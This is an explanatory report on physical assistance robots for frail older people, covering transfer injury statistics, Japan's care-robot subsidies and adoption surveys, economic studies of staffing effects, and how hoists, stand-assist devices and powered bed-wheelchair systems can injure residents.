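# Physical assistance robots for frail and elderly people and their safety record

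## What physical assistance robots do and whom they assist

Physical assistance robots are powered machines, with sensors or automatic control, that help to move, support or care for a person's body. Some lift people out of bed or steady them as they walk. Others wash or feed people who cannot do so alone, and some are worn by care workers to reduce the load on their backs. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) defines the group more broadly as any robot that helps through physical interaction, which includes artificial limbs and robotic arms that fetch objects. Japanese policy uses the term "care robot", whose official categories also include bed sensors and communication devices.

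Disabled people of all ages use physical assistance robots. Frail older people can be injured especially easily while being helped, even during an ordinary move from bed to wheelchair.

### A transfer by hand

A transfer moves a person from one place to another, such as from a bed to a wheelchair. Without a machine, a single worker often does it facing the resident, who sits on the edge of the bed with her feet on the floor. The worker presses both knees against the resident's knees to stop them buckling, holds her trunk and pulls her up to standing. They turn together until the wheelchair is behind her, and the worker lowers her into it.

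The resident can be hurt at every stage of a transfer. A pull on the arm can hurt a stiff shoulder. *Implementation of observational pain management protocol to improve pain management*, a trial plan for residents with dementia, includes advice to grasp the shoulders and hips when moving someone in bed, and to brace painful knees during a transfer. Once the resident is upright, her knees may give way. The worker then turns her, a step many staff called dangerous when Wu and Shino (2021), in *Hip Lift Transfer Assistive System for Reducing Burden on Caregiver's Waist*, asked about toilet transfers at nine nursing homes in Tokyo. Her shin can catch a footrest during the turn, and if the worker's grip tires, she drops the last few centimetres onto the seat.

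The worker is most vulnerable in the lower back. Wu and Shino filmed four experienced staff as they raised, held and lowered two students who pretended to be completely limp, and estimated the load on the spine from the movement and the forces on the floor. In the recording they describe in detail, compression of the lower back stayed above 3,400 newtons, roughly the weight of 350 kilograms, for most of the movement. They took that limit from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research. About two seconds in, the student's knees buckled, and the force in the worker's arms and back rose at the same moment. The experiment was tiny and used students instead of residents, but it does show that the dangers to resident and worker are connected, because the worker is most likely to strain something just as the resident starts to fall.

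Residents in the Tokyo homes needed at least eight transfers a day, and one worker on duty might move 15 to 20 people before breakfast.

### Why a small error injures a frail person

Frailty is a loss of strength and physical reserve, so that even a small fall, knock or illness can do lasting harm. Frail people often need help with activities of daily living, the basic tasks of caring for one's own body, such as bathing, dressing, eating and using the toilet. Several of these begin with a transfer, which is a move from one surface to another, such as from a bed to a chair. A person who cannot stand alone therefore needs someone to lift or support them throughout the day.

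Old skin is thin, and its layers are poorly attached to each other. A sling edge or a hand dragged sideways across a forearm can peel off the top layer with a force that would only leave a red mark on a younger person. When bones are weak, a fall from standing height can cause a fracture. *The Effect of Fall Biomechanics on Risk for Hip Fracture* draws on video of 2,377 falls by 646 residents of two Canadian care homes, and two of the hip fractures it describes happened during ordinary movements. A 94-year-old woman tripped while walking, twisted as she fell and landed on the side of her pelvis. An 84-year-old woman lost her balance while standing and turning, which residents also have to do during a transfer.

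A drop in blood pressure is harder to anticipate. When anyone stands up, gravity draws blood into the legs, and a healthy body responds within seconds by narrowing the blood vessels and speeding up the heart. In many older people this response is late or weak, and they feel faint. A machine can therefore lift someone smoothly to the right height, and she may still pass out in its supports, perhaps a minute or two after the lift has finished.

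A healthy adult who feels a strap slip will grab a rail or shout, but a frail resident may react too slowly for this last safeguard to work. A resident with dementia may not understand what the machine is doing, whether or not she has the legal capacity to agree to its use. Staff in the Tokyo homes said one reason they used no moving equipment was that it alarmed residents.

Nanavati and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of robots meant for disabled or older people and found that half had no participants with disabilities.

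### The machines, and who controls the movement

Lifts do the heaviest work. A hoist raises a person in a sling hung from a wheeled frame or a ceiling rail. A stand-assist device suits someone who can still sit up. It supports the chest or trunk and tilts the person forward until their hips leave the seat. Many of these machines have little more than a motor. A hoist that needs a worker to fit the sling, press a button and steer is not a robot by the definition above, but it belongs in any comparison because it is what a home would use instead of a robot.

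Robot designers hope to remove the drawbacks of hoists. Satpute, Candiotti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Participatory Action Design and Engineering of Powered Personal Transfer System* that getting the sling underneath a person can involve lifting and sliding them, and that hanging in the air can make them anxious and puts them at risk of falling. Their prototype joins a powered bed to a powered wheelchair. The worker plugs the chair into the bed, which stops the chair from driving off, then holds down a button. The chair's backrest swings aside while part of the bed rises to support the person's back. The seat and bed rotate together until the person is lying flat, and a moving sheet draws them up the mattress until sensors detect that their feet have cleared the end or their head has reached the top.

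The sequence is automatic in that sensors check each position before the next step begins. But it runs only while the worker keeps a finger on the button, and the worker may have to support the person as she leans forward to let the backrest pass. Many care machines are partly automatic in this way. *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device* describes a more manual design, in which a motor does the lifting and a worker stays in direct contact with the person throughout.

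An exoskeleton is a frame or suit, worn on the body, that adds force at the joints or back to movements the wearer starts. It helps a care worker's back straighten under load, and it can also help an older person's legs through each step. Wu and Shino found two problems with using exoskeletons for toilet transfers. HAL, a powered suit that can assist movement of the whole body, takes too long to put on and take off in a care home where staff have to work fast. A suit worn by the worker also doesn't stop the resident's knees from buckling.

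The older person steers a powered walker, while motors in the wheels push it uphill and brakes engage automatically if it starts to roll away downhill. Some bathing machines are powered chairs or stretchers that a worker lowers into a tub, while others enclose the body and run a washing cycle by themselves.

Robot arms that feed people work close to the face, carrying food from plate to mouth, and often let the user choose when to take each bite. Research arms have also wiped people's skin and pulled sleeves onto their arms. Nanavati and colleagues found plenty of work on feeding but little on dressing, bathing and grooming, which many people need help with. They found none on toileting or getting out of bed, which may need special hardware outside the types of robot they reviewed.

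Humanoids have a human-like trunk and two arms, on legs or on wheels. They are attractive because one machine might do several of these jobs in rooms built for people. Their control is the least settled, because the same robot can run a program by itself or have a person steer it from another room.

### Three terms for counting harm

An adverse event is harm to a person during use of a device, whether or not the device caused it. If a resident faints in a stand-assist device and bruises her ribs on the chest pad, that is an adverse event even though the device worked as designed.

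A near miss is an event that could have caused injury but did not, such as a sling loop slipping off its hook while the resident is still lying on the mattress. Where staff report near misses, they can far outnumber injuries. JOHAS, which runs Japan's Rosai hospitals, graded 68,135 incident reports for the year to March 2026 in *令和７年度 労災病院医療上のインシデント等の発生状況* (2026). In 72% of them, staff had caught the error in time or it had not affected the patient.

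An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by exposure, which is the number of uses, hours or users. Two injuries would be unacceptable in 500 transfers but remarkably few in five million. A home with 50 residents who each need help with eight transfers a day carries out about 146,000 transfers a year, so even a very rare fault would eventually occur.

Official figures measure exposure in different ways. Australian care homes must report the percentage of residents who fell. The Australian Department of Health's *National Aged Care Quality Indicator Program (QI Program) Quick Reference Guide* (2025) defines a fall as coming to rest inadvertently on the floor or another lower level, including a crash mat. This measure does not count the number of falls, according to GEN Aged Care Data's *Residential Aged Care Quality Indicators October to December 2025 Technical notes*, so a resident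 who falls ten times in a quarter counts the same as one who falls once.

### Injuries without robots: the workers

Care workers are injured at a high rate, at least in the United States. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nursing and Residential Care Facilities* page lists 5.5 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024. The bureau's later release, *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), indicates that about one of those 5.5 was an illness. That leaves about 4.5 injuries, compared with 2.2 in private industry as a whole. Illness in care facilities dropped sharply in 2025, while the injury rate stayed about the same.

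Many injuries to care workers would still happen if a machine did all the lifting. In *Nonfatal Injuries Among Skilled Nursing and Residential Care Facility Workers*, Saif, Reichard and colleagues used records from a sample of US emergency departments for 2015 to 2022 to estimate a rate of 302 treated injuries per 10,000 full-time workers. Overexertion and similar bodily strain accounted for 38% of the injuries, violence (mostly by other people) for 24%, and falls, slips and trips for 16%.

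Japan's health and labour ministry (厚生労働省) reports in *介護施設における労働災害の防止について* that social welfare facilities, which include care homes, had 3.07 injuries per 1,000 workers in 2024, against 2.35 for all industries. The rate looks far lower than the American one partly because it counts only injuries that kept someone off work for four days or more. Among these injuries, staff falls and overexertion were almost level in 2022, at 35.0% and 34.3%, according to earlier ministry slides, *安全衛生行政施策（介護施設関係）について* (2024). Overexertion accounts for a larger share of injuries during hands-on care. In *社会福祉施設のうち老人福祉施設等の労働災害状況(令和７年)*, the Saga prefecture labour office (佐賀労働局) recorded 30 staff injuries during such care in homes and services for older people in 2025, of which 24 were overexertion.

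*Caregiving activities causing occupational low back pain in Japanese social welfare facilities* (Iwakiri, Miki and Sasaki, 2026) is the most detailed study of transfers. It uses accident reports from 2018 and 2019 on 2,722 back injuries that each kept a hospital or welfare facility worker off work for at least four days. Transfers accounted for 52% of the injuries, and the most common transfer was from bed to wheelchair. Of the injured workers, 84.5% had been working alone.

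Only six of the 2,722 injuries happened with a transfer device in use: three with a sliding board, two with a sliding sheet and one with a lift. Devices may well protect backs, but these figures can't prove it because the reports do not record how many transfers staff made with and without a device. If staff rarely used devices, about six injuries would be expected even if devices gave no protection. Iwakiri and colleagues take the number mainly as a sign that lifting by hand is still common.

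British figures are less alarming. HSE's *Human health and social work activities statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) found that about 1.1% of health and social care workers reported a muscle, joint or bone disorder from work, which is not statistically different from the 1.2% across all industries. But the sector includes hospitals and dental practices, so the rate in care homes could be much higher than the sector average.

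### Injuries without robots: the residents

Falls account for most of the harm recorded among residents. New Zealand's care homes reported 2,004 serious harm events in the year to June 2025, and 1,154 of them were falls, according to the Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Aged residential care analysis of harm (adverse) events 2024/2025* (2026). Japanese cities collect similar reports from care providers. *令和７年度 介護保険事業者における事故報告集計について* (2026) lists 66 accidents in Hofu (防府市), of which 53 were falls, and 52 of the 66 involved a fracture.

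Yokkaichi City's accident report, *令和7年度下半期分事故報告について*, lists 122 injury accidents, including 70 fractures, for the six months to March 2026. It also lists three deaths, all of residents who choked on or inhaled food at meals. The providers' explanations included too little care over the speed of eating. Feeding by human carers can be fatal, and a feeding arm's safety should be compared with that risk.

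The comparison is much harder to make for lifting machines, because these headline counts combine falls by residents moving on their own with falls that happen while a worker is transferring them. The Canadian camera footage helps little, since it covered dining rooms, lounges and hallways, and many transfers take place in bedrooms and bathrooms. There are hints that transfers are risky. *Comparison of two methods of bed-to/from-wheelchair transfer in patients with hemiparetic stroke* cites them as the most common activity leading to falls in people who have had a stroke. *Design and User Evaluation of a Wheelchair Mounted Robotic Assisted Transfer Device* attributes 8.1% of 770 fatal wheelchair accidents in the US between 1973 and 1987 to falls during transfers. Neither finding is a rate of injury per transfer by hand, which is the figure a robot's injury rate would need to be compared with.

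The Japan Geriatrics Society and an association of Japanese care facilities, in their *Statement on falls in long‐term care facilities* (2022), hold that some high-risk residents will fall whatever staff do to prevent it, and that an injury is not in itself evidence of negligence. A robot's safety record should therefore not be compared with a baseline of zero falls. The right comparison also depends on how a home already lifts its residents. Nursing organisations in Britain and Australia have promoted "no lift" policies, which replace manual lifting with equipment, since the 1990s. In a home that follows one, the alternative to a new robot is a hoist. In the Tokyo homes it would more often be manual lifting, because staff who had transfer boards and other aids found them too much trouble and stopped using them.

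## Adoption and results in Japanese care homes

Few countries besides Japan have put care robots into wide use. Japan has subsidised them for more than a decade because it is running short of care workers. It will need about 2.72 million of them in 2040, some 570,000 more than it has now, according to an official projection cited in Japan Research Institute's *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査* (2025). Japanese care homes have also had robots long enough to give some of them up, often the ones for lifting.

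### How the programme works

The economy ministry leads the programme's work on developing machines, and the health ministry leads on trying them out in care homes. In 2012 they drew up a list of priority categories of machine for public funding, which they revised in 2017. The version in force since April 2025 has nine fields divided into 16 items, which the health ministry sets out in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). Seven of the items are for moving or washing a person: two kinds of transfer aid, three kinds of mobility aid, a machine that helps with clothes and movements in the toilet, and bathing equipment. The three fields added in 2025 cover rehabilitation exercises, nutrition and dementia support. The ministries also changed "robot technology" in the list's name to "care technology".

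The official definition of a transfer aid excludes sling hoists and requires that one worker be able to manage the whole transfer with the device. Workers must be able to put on and take off a wearable device without help. A floor-standing device must supply at least part of the lifting force and need no building work.

Purchase subsidies began in 2015, when the central government gave Japan's 47 prefectures (regional authorities) money to improve long-term care and let them spend some of it on robots. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2017 the subsidy usually covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot, on a first-come, first-served basis. Some prefectures also limited how many robots each home could claim for. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered a subsidy.

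Public insurance pays Japanese care homes a regulated fee for each resident, and since the 2024 revision of these fees, homes can also earn a supplement for improving productivity. The upper tier of the supplement requires monitoring devices for every resident, intercoms for all staff, software for care records and evidence of results. The lower tier requires less equipment, and neither tier requires a machine that lifts people. In August 2025, 22.1% of about 78,000 services claimed the lower tier and only 2.7% claimed the upper. Among providers on the lower tier, 61.6% said they had not moved up partly because it was difficult to buy monitoring devices for every resident.

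One incentive is a relaxed staffing rule for a class of residential home that includes private homes providing their own care. These homes may employ fewer care staff than the normal ratio requires if they use several technologies, reorganise the work and can show that care has not suffered. By mid-January 2026, the ministry knew of only 27 homes, out of about 6,000 in the class, that had taken up the offer. One of them told interviewers that it had added an eight-hour night shift alongside its 16-hour one so that staff could take naps, but that it was hard to draw up a roster with so few people at night. Of 479 homes that had not applied, 38.2% did not want to operate at the lower staffing level.

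### What homes own

The best recent figures come from the health ministry's survey of September to November 2025. It went to 19,606 providers of 22 kinds of care service, including home visits and day centres, and 6,875 (35.1%) replied. The researchers picked providers at random within each kind of service, then added others that were already claiming the productivity supplement or similar payments, to be sure of hearing from enough users of technology.

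The researchers left that second group out of the adoption rates because it would have inflated them. The rates below are based on 2,565 residential and overnight services from the random draw. The figures on prices and abandoned devices cover every owner who replied, including those in the second group. Only 446 of the 903 owners of transfer devices were in the random draw, so the 903 over-represent providers that had already organised themselves around technology.

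| Type of device | Residential services that had it | Owners who had stopped using it | Median price per device | Average year of first purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 15.8% | 18.7% of 903 | ¥474,000 | 2020 |
| Mobility | 4.4% | 11.8% of 262 | ¥500,000 | 2019 |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.7% of 1,499 | ¥2,667,000 | 2016 |
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% of 2,769 | ¥150,000 | 2020 |

Monitoring devices are mostly sensors that alert staff when a resident moves or leaves the bed. Their share has risen quickly from 30.0% in fiscal 2022. About 90% of Japan's special nursing homes, the main type for long stays, now use care technology, but this figure is easy to misread because a home can qualify with an intercom or a record-keeping program.

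The 15.8% figure for transfer devices overstates the number of robots. According to the full survey report, 61.2% of the 903 owners had a sling hoist, which the official definition of a transfer aid excludes, and 21.3% had an assist suit. Of the 192 providers with suits, 141 had a kind with no motor, which relies on springs, elastic or something similar, and only 45 had a powered one. The survey did not ask separately about stand-assist devices. The share of homes with a powered, sensing machine for transfers therefore cannot be calculated from these answers, but it could be far below 15.8%.

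### Why lifting equipment falls out of use

Nearly one in five homes that owned transfer devices had stopped using them, about ten times the share for monitoring devices. The age of the equipment does not explain the gap, because homes had bought both kinds at about the same time on average, and bathing equipment is older than either but rarely abandoned. Homes keep using bathing equipment even though it is heavy and expensive and handles residents' bodies.

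Among the 169 providers that had given up transfer devices, the most common reason was that the device had not produced the effect they expected. Providers usually gave up mobility, bathing and monitoring devices because the residents who needed them had left or died. A home that stopped using a walker for this reason may well use it again for another resident, but a home disappointed by a transfer device is less likely to go back to it.

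The survey had no question about what exactly had disappointed these former owners. The nearest evidence comes from 126 providers still using transfer and mobility equipment, who answered more detailed questions about the device they used most. Of these, 31.7% said the time needed to fit the device was a problem, and 38.1% mentioned the work of storing, preparing and inspecting it. A worker who can move someone by hand in a minute has little reason to fetch a machine, particularly when other residents are waiting.

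Just over half of the 126 homes said that introducing the device also meant new training and changes to the way they worked. Of 95 homes that described problems with these efforts, 58.9% could not get all their staff to in-house training sessions. In a home with several shifts, this leaves some workers able to use the machine while others still lift by hand.

Thirty of the 126 providers had at least one device that went unused in the week before they answered. Eighteen of these said the intended resident was no longer there, five said staff had refused to use it, four said it was broken and unrepaired, and two said a resident or family had refused. The five with reluctant staff most often cited a preference for caring by hand, and none chose worry about the machine's safety. The numbers are very small and come from providers that had kept using at least some of their equipment, but they suggest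 that inconvenience may matter more than fear about safety.

Transfer devices appeal to care homes partly because they let one worker do a job that used to take two. About 80% of the 126 respondents agreed that their device had made this possible, and 15.1% reported concern or resistance about making the change. That caution is reasonable, because a second worker can notice a slipping strap or take the resident's weight if the machine stops. Homes that remove the second worker lose this safeguard, and nobody has measured how much protection it provides.

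### Prices, perceived benefits and reasons for not buying

A transfer device cost 570,000 yen on average, with a median of 474,000. Monitoring devices cost less individually, but a home bought about 30 of them and only three or four transfer devices. Its total spending therefore averaged about 6.9 million yen on monitoring devices and 1.7 million on transfer devices. Around a third of owners left the price questions blank, and the figures exclude rented equipment.

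Most owners were pleased with their devices. Of the 903 with transfer devices, 83.9% felt that the devices had reduced physical or mental strain on staff, and 74.0% felt that transfers had become safer or more reassuring for residents. Half had wanted to prevent accidents and near misses, but only 39.0% felt they had succeeded. Similarly, 51.2% had hoped to get better at recruiting and keeping staff, but 28.7% saw an improvement. Among owners of monitoring devices, 73.9% felt that the devices helped prevent accidents.

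These answers are weak evidence of safety. The person who filled in the form may well have chosen the device, and only 44.9% of transfer device owners said they tracked its effects. A manager can believe that transfers have become safer without having counted injuries before and after the purchase.

Providers that owned none of the listed technologies were mostly put off by money. There were 1,292 of them, of every service type, and they could choose several reasons:

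- 67.9% said the purchase price was too high, and 48.8% the running costs.
- 36.1% pointed to the training and reorganisation they would need.
- 29.3% saw no problem that called for such technology.
- 24.2% said there was too little data on its effects to decide.
- 15.6% were worried about the safety of residents or staff.

Many of the providers behind the last figure visit people at home or run day centres, and the question covered everything from hoists to software, so the figure does not show how many care homes think lifting machines are dangerous. Among the 126 current users of transfer and mobility equipment, 5.6% named safety worries as a problem. Experience may have reassured them, or providers with stronger worries may never have bought a machine or have stopped using it.

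Only 6.6% of the 1,292 reluctant providers had ever applied for a subsidy. Among those that knew they had not applied, about half said there was no device they wanted.

### What the subsidies reveal about staffing

Eggleston and colleagues tried to find out whether robots change how a nursing home runs, which opinions about the robots cannot show. Their data came from 2017, when the machines were newer and rarer. Of the 857 homes they took from a national survey, 26.0% had at least one robot. Monitoring robots were the most common, in 14.9% of homes, while 7.7% had transfer robots.

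After statistical adjustment, homes with robots had about 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses than similar homes without them, but only the difference in nurses was statistically significant. This comparison is misleading because homes that buy robots differ in other ways. They tend to be larger and to have a personnel manager, and some may buy robots because they cannot find workers, which would make robots appear to hurt staffing even if they helped.

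What the researchers needed was something that pushed some homes to buy robots for reasons unrelated to their staffing. They used the subsidies. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots in 2017 and others none, so two similar homes on either side of a prefectural border could face very different prices. Economists call such an outside push an instrumental variable. The calculation has three steps:

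1. For each prefecture, divide the number of robots it planned to subsidise by its number of nursing homes. The result ranged from 0 to 1.16, with an average of 0.21 among the homes studied.
2. Estimate how strongly this number predicts whether a home has a robot. One extra planned robot per home raised the chance by about 43 percentage points.
3. Estimate how much staffing differs with the same number, and divide that difference by the result of step 2. On the published figures, one extra planned robot per home went with roughly 12% more care workers, and 12 divided by 0.43 gives the reported effect of 28%.

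The same method produced estimates of 39% more nurses and 26% more staff overall in homes that adopted robots. The increase was entirely among non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits. The estimates for regular staff were close to zero or slightly negative. These homes were also 26 percentage points less likely to report problems keeping staff, though the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from about 2 to 50 points.

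For these numbers to measure the effect of robots, the subsidies must have influenced purchases, and the statistical evidence that they did is strong. Prefectures with generous subsidies must also not have differed from the others in other ways that affect staffing. Eggleston and colleagues checked this as far as they could. Unemployment, the shortage of care workers and the ageing of the population looked similar in prefectures with and without subsidies, and the analysis adjusts for these factors and for population forecasts to 2040.

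The assumption that subsidies affected staffing only through robot purchases is less certain. The money came from a fund for improving care in general, so a prefecture keen on robots might also have spent more on recruiting care workers. The analysis controls for whether a prefecture had recruitment subsidies but not for their size. It also counts only whether a home had a robot, not how many it had. If a subsidy led a home with one robot to buy five more, the method would attribute the effect of all six to the first, making the estimate too high.

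The size of the result is somewhat suspicious. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 extra people, in homes that had mostly bought a few sensors or lifting aids within the past few years. The percentages are also approximations from results on a logarithmic scale. The exact increases are 32% for care workers and 47% for nurses, and the number of non-regular care workers nearly triples, rather than roughly doubling as stated in the paper. Meanwhile, the homes' revenue did not grow measurably.

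Homes may have replaced some full-time posts with several part-time ones, which would reconcile these findings. The survey counted people, not hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that the total amount of care may not have changed. Their university's summary, Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, makes stronger claims than the paper, stating that the researchers isolated the technology's causal effects. An earlier version of the study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), also found lower monthly wages for regular nurses, which the researchers took as a sign that the work had become lighter.

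Robots probably did not lead the homes in the study to cut staff. Similarly, in the ministry's recent survey, only 3.3% of the 2,705 providers using monitoring devices had reduced the number of people on duty at night. But the study analyzed all types of robot together, and monitoring robots were about twice as common as transfer robots, so it can't show that transfer robots keep workers in their jobs.

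### Restraints, bedsores and falls

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), a second study by three of the same economists, does separate the types of robot. This panel study followed Japanese homes through surveys in early 2020 and 2022, and it looks at residents as well as staff. The journal *Labour Economics* published the results in 2025.

Homes with more robots kept their workers longer, used physical restraints less and had fewer bedsores. Bedsores are wounds that form when someone lies or sits in one position for too long. A summary from the Cato Institute makes clear that most of this good news belongs to monitoring robots:

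- **Monitoring robots** had the strongest link with staffing and with the drop in restraints and bedsores. The average home had 7.7 of them in 2020, and doubling that number went with about 3% more caregiving staff, or 1.2 people.
- **Transfer robots** went with more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists, as monitoring robots did. The summary gives no separate result for restraints or bedsores.
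- **Mobility robots** went with more falls.

Staff sometimes restrain a resident because they are afraid she will get up unseen. A sensor that alerts them when she moves could reduce the use of restraints by giving them another option. Lee's broader explanation, reported by the Kellogg Institute, is that robots take over strenuous tasks and leave workers more time for those that need human touch and judgement. This could also apply to lifting machines, but the results by robot type do not establish it.

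None of these links proves that robots caused the change, and Eggleston and colleagues call the panel results correlational. A home that improves its management might buy sensors and stop using restraints in the same year. The pandemic also disrupted every home between the two surveys, although the researchers tried to adjust for this. The staffing effect is far smaller than in the subsidy study. Doubling the number of sensors differs from buying a first robot, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but 3% seems more believable.

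The link between mobility robots and more falls could mean that the devices are unsafe, or that residents who used to sit all day are now walking, which brings a risk of falling along with the benefits of exercise. Counting falls per hour of walking would help distinguish these explanations, but the published summary gives only the association. In their 2017 data, the same economists counted bathing and toileting aids as mobility robots. If they kept that grouping, some of the falls may have had nothing to do with walking.

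The staff who use the machines may be changing too. Engineers Ireland's *study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention* reports Lee's finding that robot use was associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced workers and less demand for experienced ones. This may matter little for a bed sensor, but the safety of a lifting machine depends on how well staff fit the sling or position the resident's feet, so a home that buys one while hiring more novices would need to train them especially well.

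### Which effects anyone has tested

The Japan Research Institute, a consultancy, reviewed the evidence for Japan's medical research agency, AMED. For each type of device, it listed the main products, their possible benefits for staff, residents and the care home, and the trials that had tested for them. Many of the trials came from manufacturers or from public programmes set up to promote the technology.

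Monitoring devices have the best record. Between 2020 and 2023 the health ministry tested them in 155 facilities, where researchers timed staff at work and asked for their opinions. Night rounds took less time, and residents' quality of life rose slightly or stayed the same. However, the follow-up lasted only two or three months, and evidence of fewer accidents came from only a few homes.

Nearly all the evidence on transfer devices comes from staff questionnaires. Staff reported less strain and back pain, but each trial used different questions, so researchers can't combine the answers. The trials were also small. One of the larger ones, in Nagoya in 2020, involved 33 staff and five residents at a single type of facility. After three months, 18 of the staff felt less physical strain and nine had less back pain.

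The review classes every outcome related to residents' safety as untested for transfer devices: falls during transfers, accidents and near misses across the home. It also found no tests of whether the devices help homes retain staff. Its list of trials includes one partial exception, a second Nagoya trial in 2022 that followed two residents and reported fewer injuries to them during transfers.

The evidence for other machines that handle the body is no better. Trials of powered walkers measured muscle, daily abilities and quality of life but not falls, the outcome that looked worse in the panel study. For bathing machines, the review found only staff comments, such as that preparation took less time and they worried less about injuries. Homes have still bought a great deal of bathing equipment.

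The gap may persist, because the review recommended concentrating on other devices. It estimated a potential market of 2.4 billion yen for transfer devices, compared with 162 billion yen for monitoring in care facilities, and set transfer devices aside because demand for them was relatively low. That decision makes commercial sense, but the review estimated demand by asking providers what they would like to buy, and the providers had no good evidence on whether the machines prevent injuries.

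## Machines that lift and transfer people

Three kinds of machine can take over the heavy part of a transfer, and they suit people with different amounts of strength. A hoist can carry someone who cannot sit up, while a stand-assist device requires the person to bear some weight on their legs. The Association for Technical Aids (テクノエイド協会), a Japanese foundation for assistive equipment, describes stand-assist devices in *はじめてのスタンディングリフト* as filling the gap between a sliding board and a hoist. A powered bed-to-wheelchair system moves the person without suspending them or standing them up, but it works only with its own bed and chair.

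The association also publishes training cases for care staff based on near misses with this equipment. It compiled a similar casebook for the health ministry, *福祉用具ヒヤリハット事例集2024* (2025), by analysing published accident information and reports from municipalities and care providers and adapting them for teaching. These cases help explain how a lift goes wrong, but estimating how often this happens would require regulators' counts of lift incidents and a measure of how much lifts are used.

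### The sling hoist

The person operating a hoist still does most of the work of a transfer. In *Time Efficiency and Ergonomic Assessment of a Robotic Wheelchair Transfer System*, Satpute, Uribe and colleagues (2024) taught eight novices to move someone from a wheelchair to a bed with a hand-cranked hydraulic hoist. Most of the steps came before or after the lift.

Before using the hoist, the worker slides the sling down behind the resident's back, tucks it under her bottom and lifts each leg to bring the leg pieces under her thighs. Dragging the fabric can tear thin skin, and a knot or fold left under a thigh will press into it once the sling carries her weight. A sling that is too big may let her slip through the opening beneath her.

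Next the worker wheels the hoist up, presses a pedal to spread its legs, locks the wheels and hooks the sling to the bar, using longer straps for the upper body than for the legs. The straps set the angle at which the resident hangs, so a mistake can tip her out. In one of the association's cases, a family carer trying out a borrowed lift wrongly fitted a sling that had separate leg pieces, and the person in it pitched forwards and nearly fell. The family had watched a demonstration and been given a manual with photographs, but the carer had forgotten the method by the time it was needed. The association recommends practising several times, because many people cannot learn to fit a sling just by watching.

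The worker then raises the resident by turning a knob to close the hydraulic valve and working the crank, or by pressing a button if the hoist has a motor. As the resident leaves the seat, her whole weight hangs from an arm in front of the mast, and the hoist's spread legs keep the frame upright. A&D, which makes a powered lift with a built-in weighing scale, warns in its guide that the machine may topple if someone operates it with the legs closed. The novices often forgot to widen the base or lock the wheels, although the researchers had let them practise until they seemed proficient.

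Lifts that stand in a fixed place can tip too. In another case, someone swung the loaded arm of a bedside lift past its permitted range to set a person down, and the whole frame began to lean. These lifts rely on the weight of the bed or a broad base to stay upright. They cannot carry a person round to the far side of the bed, so the worker has to put the wheelchair or commode within reach of the arm before starting.

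While the resident is in the air, the worker pushes the hoist with one hand and steadies her with the other. She may swing, and if she reaches out for something to hold, her fingers can end up between the bar and the mast. Fright can also make her stiffen, and if she straightens her hips, she may slide towards the front edge of the sling.

When the worker opens the valve, the person's own weight brings her down, and how far the worker turns the knob determines her speed. The novices often turned it too quickly, and the person landed hard. Satpute and colleagues worried that this could harm someone with a spinal cord injury, and an old person with brittle vertebrae might be at similar risk. To remove the sling, the worker lifts her legs again, rolls her onto one side and then the other, and pulls the fabric out from under her, which again risks tearing her skin.

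### The stand-assist device

The Hug is a motorized Japanese stand-assist device without a sling. FUJI has sold about 6,000 machines in the series, according to *移乗サポートロボットHug L1*, its data sheet for the model that went on sale in March 2026. The L1 weighs 30 kg, costs 1,030,000 yen and has a two-button hand control.

The resident sits near the edge of the bed with her feet on the Hug's base and her shins against a pad. She leans onto a chest pad, with a support under each armpit, and holds the handles. The worker checks her position and presses a button. The supports rise and draw her forwards, her hips leave the mattress, and her feet, chest and armpits share her weight. The worker then turns the machine until the wheelchair is behind her and lowers her into it. She doesn't have to shuffle round on weak legs in someone's arms, the step that staff in the Tokyo homes called dangerous. The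 Hug can also hold her upright in a toilet or changing room while the worker helps with her clothes.

The drawback is that the resident has to do some of the holding. FUJI recommends the machine for people who have a firm upper body and can sit on the edge of a bed, grip with their armpits and understand the worker's instructions. As a rough guide, FUJI suggests a maximum weight of 100 kg and care needs of levels 1 to 3 on Japan's five-level scale. Residents of the Tokyo homes that Wu and Shino visited averaged about level 4, so the typical resident would have needed more help than the machine is meant to give.

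A person who grips too weakly, or lets go halfway up, can come out of the supports. In one near miss, a worker had not pushed the pads far enough under a person's arms, and the pads slipped out as the person got up from the bed and lost their balance backwards. The association advises workers to seat the person near the edge and get them to grip the rail firmly and keep their chest against the pad. Someone who cannot grip needs a different model, with a belt round the back. If a resident's legs give way while the pads stay in place, the resident hangs by the armpits, which could badly hurt a stiff shoulder. Official figures cited by Wu and Shino suggest that about a third of care home residents have a stiff shoulder.

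The knees are also at risk. The pad holds the shins still while the rest of the body rises, which forces the knees to straighten even if they can't. In another case, a worker relied on experience with other residents and nearly injured one whose knee would not extend. The machine could not be locked partway up, at a lower position that might have been safer. The association lists management failings among the possible causes: staff chose equipment on their own judgement, and no rule required a therapist to assess the resident first.

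When workers brace a resident's knees with their own, they can also feel her legs weakening. Carers told Wu and Shino that this warning sign would be hard to judge if a mechanical support held the knees.

### The powered bed-to-wheelchair system

With the powered bed and wheelchair, the worker doesn't have to fit a sling or lift the resident, but still has to guide the resident's body. The first difficulty comes when the resident leans forward so that the chair's backrest can swing away. At the speed Satpute and colleagues measured in their 2023 design study, the backrest takes about 19 seconds to move, and the prototype has nothing to hold the resident's trunk. If the resident slumps or pushes backwards, the worker has only one hand free to support them because the other is holding down the button.

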